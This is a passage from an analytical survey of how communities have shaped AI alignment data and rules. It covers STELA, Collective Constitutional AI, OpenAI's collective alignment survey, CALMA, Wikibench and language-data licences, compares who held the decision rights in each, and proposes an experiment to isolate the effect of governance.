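A developer that asks for people's opinions but keeps all five rights is consulting a community. The more of these rights the community holds, the more it governs the collection. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) borrows a similar distinction from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which ranks consultation that officials are free to ignore well below partnership and citizen control.

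A dataset's name doesn't reliably indicate who holds these rights. For example, Zhang and colleagues used a hired workforce to collect Meta's Community Alignment dataset, and the researchers made most of the decisions.

### From focus groups to rules

Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *STELA*, wanted to know which rules historically marginalised groups in the United States would set for chatbots. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, recruited 44 people from four groups: women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian people. The process had four stages:

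1. Experts on hate speech listed harmful themes for each group. A language model generated conversations on these themes, and the researchers picked 6 to 10 for each session.
2. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were, discussed them in groups of four to six, and rated them again. Each community had two sessions. At the first, participants could name missing themes, which the researchers used to prepare the second.
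3. Two researchers turned the comments into rules. When a participant said a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", they wrote that a chatbot should not be rude or judgmental. After merging similar rules, they had 38.
4. Outside experts checked the rules against what participants had said.

In one conversation, a chatbot told a prospective student from rural Southeast Asia that after five years as a software engineer they were "no longer considered underprivileged" and could not get a scholarship. Participants objected that this could discourage someone from applying, and one would have preferred the chatbot to say that it couldn't tell.

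The researchers compared the 38 rules with those that developers had written for Claude, Llama 2 and Sparrow, an earlier DeepMind chatbot. They sorted all the rules into ten categories, sometimes putting one rule in several. Impartiality accounted for 21 percent of the STELA classifications, 4 percent of Sparrow's, and none of Claude's or Llama 2's. Avoiding harm accounted for 11 percent of STELA's and between 31 and 73 percent of each developer's.

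The choice of conversations may explain part of this difference. The researchers left out the most toxic ones, partly to protect participants, so people had less reason to propose rules against threats or harassment. Comparisons between the four groups are even less certain. Helpfulness made up 27 percent of the Southeast Asian group's classifications and 10 percent of the women's, but these percentages represent only eight and two rules, respectively.

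Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the process was not fully participatory, since participants did not write the rules or control the study's materials. The researchers did not train a model on the rules, and they say it is not yet known whether such rules prevent harm better than developers' own.

### Public votes as training principles

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) trained a model on public input. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults helped write the list of principles, or constitution, that an AI judge applies in Constitutional AI. A survey company matched the participants to the population on age, gender, income and region, but could not match them on race. The researchers also excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

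Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, and participants had to cast 30 votes before adding statements of their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful and irrelevant statements, which left 275. For example, they rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution could not give the model the means to do it.

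Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus":

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

Suppose group A contains two thirds of the participants and group B the rest. If 95 percent of A and 60 percent of B agree with a statement, 83 percent of all participants agree with it, but its score is 0.57. A statement that 86 percent of each group agrees with scores 0.74. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, which put the cutoff at about 0.72. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

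*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The score protects a minority that votes distinctively enough to form its own opinion group. But if a religious minority makes up 14 percent of each group and unanimously rejects a statement that everyone else supports, the score is 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74, and the statement goes into the constitution.

### What the public constitution changed

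Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. Everything else was the same, including the prompts, the settings and the human preference data for helpfulness.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
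| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |
| Match with American political opinion (OpinionQA) | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | 2 to 3 points higher |

The public constitution did not make the model noticeably less capable. Elo scores summarize how often raters preferred each model, and a gap of 22 points means that the higher-scoring model wins about 53 percent of direct comparisons. The paper calls this measure "harmlessness" in the text but "harmfulness" in its table, so it is not certain which model the raters found safer, although the text suggests it was Anthropic's version.

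The drop in bias was comparatively large for disability, and the public constitution includes a principle about being accessible to people with disabilities. But BBQ includes questions that don't give enough information to answer, and a model that declines to guess will look less biased. The public model also declined more political questions, and Huang and colleagues attribute its poorer match with all political groups to this. Both results may therefore come largely from the public's emphasis on impartiality.

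Despite that emphasis, the public model answered some questions directly. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

These differences can't all be attributed to public participation. The two constitutions shared only about half their ideas, but they also differed in style. The public one mostly described desirable behaviour, while Anthropic's focused more on what to avoid. The researchers had also removed repetitions from the public one, whereas Anthropic's mentioned "harmless" six times. Rewriting Anthropic's constitution in the public one's style, without public input, might have produced some of the same changes. The researchers also trained only one model on each constitution.

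They also didn't measure how closely the models followed their constitutions. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated this for individual principles. Paid raters from a data-labelling company compared the finished models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the 1,002 participants would have preferred the model they helped shape.

### Later rounds at CIP and OpenAI

CIP later built a tool that lets any group write a constitution in this way. CIP's *Community Models* describes the tool's use by Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and an organization of people returning from long prison sentences. The chatbot analyses each question against the constitution, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles and revises it. The constitutions were not used to train the model.

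The former prisoners contributed knowledge that outsiders might well have lacked. Therapists employed by parole departments can pass what they hear to parole agents, so a chatbot's routine advice to talk to a therapist can be risky. The group's constitution included a rule that the chatbot should always recommend legal counsel over contacting a parole officer.

All three communities finished their constitutions, but members then didn't use the chatbots much. CIP concluded that someone using a personal assistant can tell it what they want. It now thinks collective governance is more useful where individuals can't control the system, such as a school district's AI tutor. It also found that people easily agree on values such as "be fair" but struggle to say what a chatbot should do differently.

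OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. The company chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. It generated three answers to express different opinions and added a fourth from GPT-4o. Participants ranked the four answers and explained their rankings.

OpenAI compared these preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, by having a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with this model about 80 percent of the time. Their agreement with the Spec itself may differ, because the model had already learned from data related to human preferences, which OpenAI says probably influenced its reading of the document.

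Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. The company did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant, and it did not report a comparison of models trained before and after the changes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

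Of all these projects, this one collected the data most like ordinary preference data. At six comparisons per ranking and at least five prompts per participant, the survey should contain at least about 30,000 comparisons. OpenAI published the dataset, so anyone could train a reward model on it, but the company itself used it to revise a document.

### Groups that choose what matters

*CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gave participants more freedom over the questions. The researchers wanted groups to work out for themselves which qualities matter in a chatbot for a particular use, in this case helping history students. The pilot had 11 MIT students and 15 professionals from India.

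Participants first practised the method on an unrelated subject, so that the practice examples wouldn't suggest answers. They then chatted with the assistant about any history they liked, labelled the values they saw in its replies, and met to agree on a list. The MIT students' labels for one paragraph about Thanksgiving ranged from "factual" and "dry" to "racially biased".

The students settled on six qualities, including cultural context and willingness to admit uncertainty. The Indian group chose 11, including which school of thought an answer represents. Both groups used the label "bias", but the students mostly meant racial and cultural bias, while the Indian participants emphasised religious and colonial bias. A researcher who merged the labels without talking to the participants would have missed this difference.

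A reward needs a weight for each quality as well as a list of qualities. In the earlier formula that scores answers on brevity and faith, CALMA would help choose the two qualities but not their weights. Two people may agree that cultural context matters and still want very different amounts of it. Soni and colleagues did not train a model, and they stress that their participants did not represent any community.

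Wikipedia's editors are already a community with rules for settling disputes. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that lets them create data for testing the AI models that flag damaging edits. An editor labels an edit as damaging or not, and as made in good or bad faith. The first person's label becomes the "primary" label, but any editor can change it, and those who disagree can discuss it. The system doesn't count votes, in keeping with Wikipedia's principle that "polling is not a substitute for discussion". Everyone's individual label remains visible.

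Twelve editors labelled 757 edits in this way. They also refined the label definitions and helped decide which edits belonged in the dataset. To check the labels, five other editors judged 33 edits on which Wikibench's labels differed from those of an older system that gave each edit to one person. Their verdicts matched Wikibench's labels more often than the older system's. But 43 percent of the edits in the full dataset had a label from only one editor, so many of the verdicts attributed to the community were one person's opinion.

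The older model, ORES, did better on the Wikibench data than its intended replacement, Revert-Risk, with an AUC of 0.84 compared with 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing. The developers had found Revert-Risk better in almost all scenarios when they tested how well the models predicted which edits would be undone. ORES was trained on editors' labels, while Revert-Risk was trained on which edits other people undid. In one case, a vandal had repeatedly undone an editor's repairs, and Revert-Risk flagged the repair as damaging.

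This result is useful, but community control may not have caused it. The developers had tested whether someone undid an edit, while Wikibench asked whether the edit was harmful. Hired annotators might have produced the same reversal if they had also been asked about harm. Kuo and colleagues used the labels only to evaluate existing models, not to train new ones.

### Language communities and data licences

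None of these projects gave participants much control over what happened to the data afterwards. Some language communities have tried to get that control through licences. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) presents one for recordings of isiXhosa, a South African language. Researchers can use the recordings for free, and so can African companies that obtain a commercial licence. Other companies must pay, and the money must fund more data in isiXhosa or other African languages.

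Under the licence, a company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if its largest shareholding is African. A Nigerian company therefore pays nothing, even if none of its employees speak isiXhosa.

The first dataset contains 10 hours of speech from eight people, whom the project found through an open call and existing contractor networks. Training on it reduced a speech recognition model's word error rate from 35.6 to 31.0 percent. This improvement shows that the recordings are useful, but not that the licence affected the model. Rajab and colleagues describe the curators, rather than the speakers, as the data's stewards.

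Their forecast that fees could expand the dataset to 893 hours within a year looks far too optimistic. They assume that monthly fees start at 1 percent of the original cost and grow by 20 percent a quarter. Over a year, that adds up to about 16 percent of the original cost, which would pay for less than two more hours at the same price per hour.

Māori speakers in New Zealand have kept more control over their language data. According to *Power to the People* (2022), they recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language over ten days in 2018. They refused to share the recordings with companies and set their own data sovereignty protocols, arguing that sharing would let outsiders shape the future of the language. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (2024) describes a research team that, for similar reasons, does not release its Indigenous-language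 data or models even to other researchers. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) notes that some communities go further and ask outsiders not to digitize their language at all.

Community control limits how widely data can be used, and some projects choose openness instead. *Swivuriso* (2025) releases a South African speech dataset under an ordinary open licence, CC BY 4.0, for the sake of openness, but acknowledges that such licences can undermine community ownership. Creative Commons licences are also irrevocable, so a community that changes its mind can't stop people who already have the data from using it. Even if a licence allowed withdrawal, withdrawing the data would not by itself remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

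These licences mostly concern recordings and texts. No language community appears to have applied one to preference data for a reward model.

### Who held the decision rights

| Project | Questions | Membership | Aggregation | Ownership and withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STELA | Researchers, with some themes from participants | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers hold the data |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Participants, after moderation | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers published the data, so withdrawal is impractical |
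| Community Models | Communities | Partner groups, apparently | CIP | Not stated |
| OpenAI's survey | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI published the data, so withdrawal is impractical |
| CALMA | Participants, within a set subject | Researchers | Participants, by discussion | Not stated |
| Wikibench | Editors, within two set types of label | Wikipedia, though researchers recruited the 12 | Editors, by consensus | Public, so withdrawal is impractical |
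| Esethu | Curators | Curators | Not applicable | Curators; research licence irrevocable |
| Māori recordings | Community | Community | Not described | Community controls access |

Wikibench and the Māori project come closest to community governance, and both relied on communities that could already make decisions together. The OpenAI survey had about 80 times as many participants as Wikibench, but it was a consultation by all five criteria.

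### Objections and replies

Most demographic categories have no membership list or elected leaders, so it is unclear who could speak for them. STELA, for example, treated women as a community and heard from 12 of them. Beltoft and colleagues point out that someone has to choose the first participants before any legitimate procedure for choosing them exists. Starting from an existing organization such as Wikipedia avoids part of this problem, but its editors don't necessarily speak for the many more people who only read it.

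Community control can also hide dissent. A group's leaders may hold views that many members reject, and a single community verdict repeats the problem of pooling on a smaller scale. Discussion doesn't always help. CALMA's Indian participants disagreed about how well their meeting had built consensus, with some blaming a lack of time and others their own inflexibility. Automated methods can lose dissent too. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) selects general principles partly by how close they are to the centre of everyone's stated values, which puts unusual values at a disadvantage.

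Wikibench keeps each person's label next to the shared one. Beltoft and colleagues propose that constitutions similarly mark a principle as "contested" and print the minority's version with equal standing, but only if the disagreement comes from a constituency rather than from individuals. Because so much disagreement is within demographic groups, this rule could leave most of it unrecorded.

Cost is a practical concern. STELA paid participants $150 each, or $6,600 in total, which is about $174 per rule before the cost of experts, moderators and researchers. Wikibench offered its 12 editors up to $1,800, or about $2.40 per edit. That is not far above Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more for an ordinary human comparison, and most edits got more than one label, so the cost per label was lower. Rules can be cheaper in the long run, because an AI judge can apply STELA's 38 rules to millions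 of answers.

Developers usually keep a final veto, so critics could fairly say the participation is for show. Legal and safety concerns are reasons to keep one. Experts who reviewed STELA's rules for legal and human rights problems found tensions with what participants wanted, and OpenAI's reviewers worried that permissive rules might enable mass manipulation. But OpenAI's reviewers also considered product changes already under way and practical constraints on deployment, so the veto was not limited to law and safety.

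Beltoft and colleagues tested the case for a veto in a simulation where 1,000 citizens propose principles and a committee of 50 votes on them. With half the seats reserved for developers, the process withstood attempts to insert harmful principles until more than 55 percent of citizens were acting in bad faith. With three quarters reserved, it withstood such attempts no matter how many citizens acted in bad faith.

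This result depends heavily on the simulation's assumptions. The simulated developers always act in good faith, and every principle is objectively harmful or harmless, whereas real communities and developers often disagree about which principles are harmful. The simulation is more informative about workload. The committee could handle 20 items per round, and citizens submitted 20 new proposals per round in addition to their challenges to existing principles. Even with no bad actors, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end.

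Community governance can become a source of free labour. Some Wikipedia editors declined payment because they saw the study as part of their volunteer work. One editor in the earlier interviews compared collecting judgments during normal editing to "sticking a waterwheel in a river". Unpaid labelling seems fair when the labels improve a tool that saves editors time. It would be harder to defend if a company used the same labels to build a commercial chatbot. Payment would help, as would a licence like Esethu's that charges commercial users.

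### An experiment to isolate governance

Nobody appears to have tested whether community governance itself changes a model. Collective Constitutional AI comes closest because it compared models whose training differed only in their constitutions. But researchers made the final decisions about both constitutions, and the community supplied no preference comparisons. Soni and colleagues suggest comparing models trained on CALMA's qualities with models trained on standard datasets, and Beltoft and colleagues leave training to future work.

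A cleaner experiment could involve a tenants' union that wants a chatbot for housing advice. Two reward models would start from the same base model, and each would learn from 10,000 comparisons of the same candidate answers to the same prompts. For the first, the developer would choose annotators from among the union's members, write the instructions and pool the choices. For the second, the union would decide who takes part, what makes an answer better and how to settle disagreements. It would also own the data and could withdraw it before training. Pay and training settings would be the same for both.

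Other members of the union would then compare the two tuned models without knowing which was which. About 780 independent comparisons would give the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a true win rate of 55 percent. The researchers would need to repeat the training several times. They would also need many unions, because one might be unusually well run.

If the union chose different annotators, the experiment could not distinguish their effect from that of the union's rules. A third version could separate the two by giving the union every right except choosing the annotators. The right to choose prompts needs its own test because the main experiment keeps the prompts fixed. The union could write the same number of new prompts, and members could then judge both models on a mixture of the union's prompts and the developer's.
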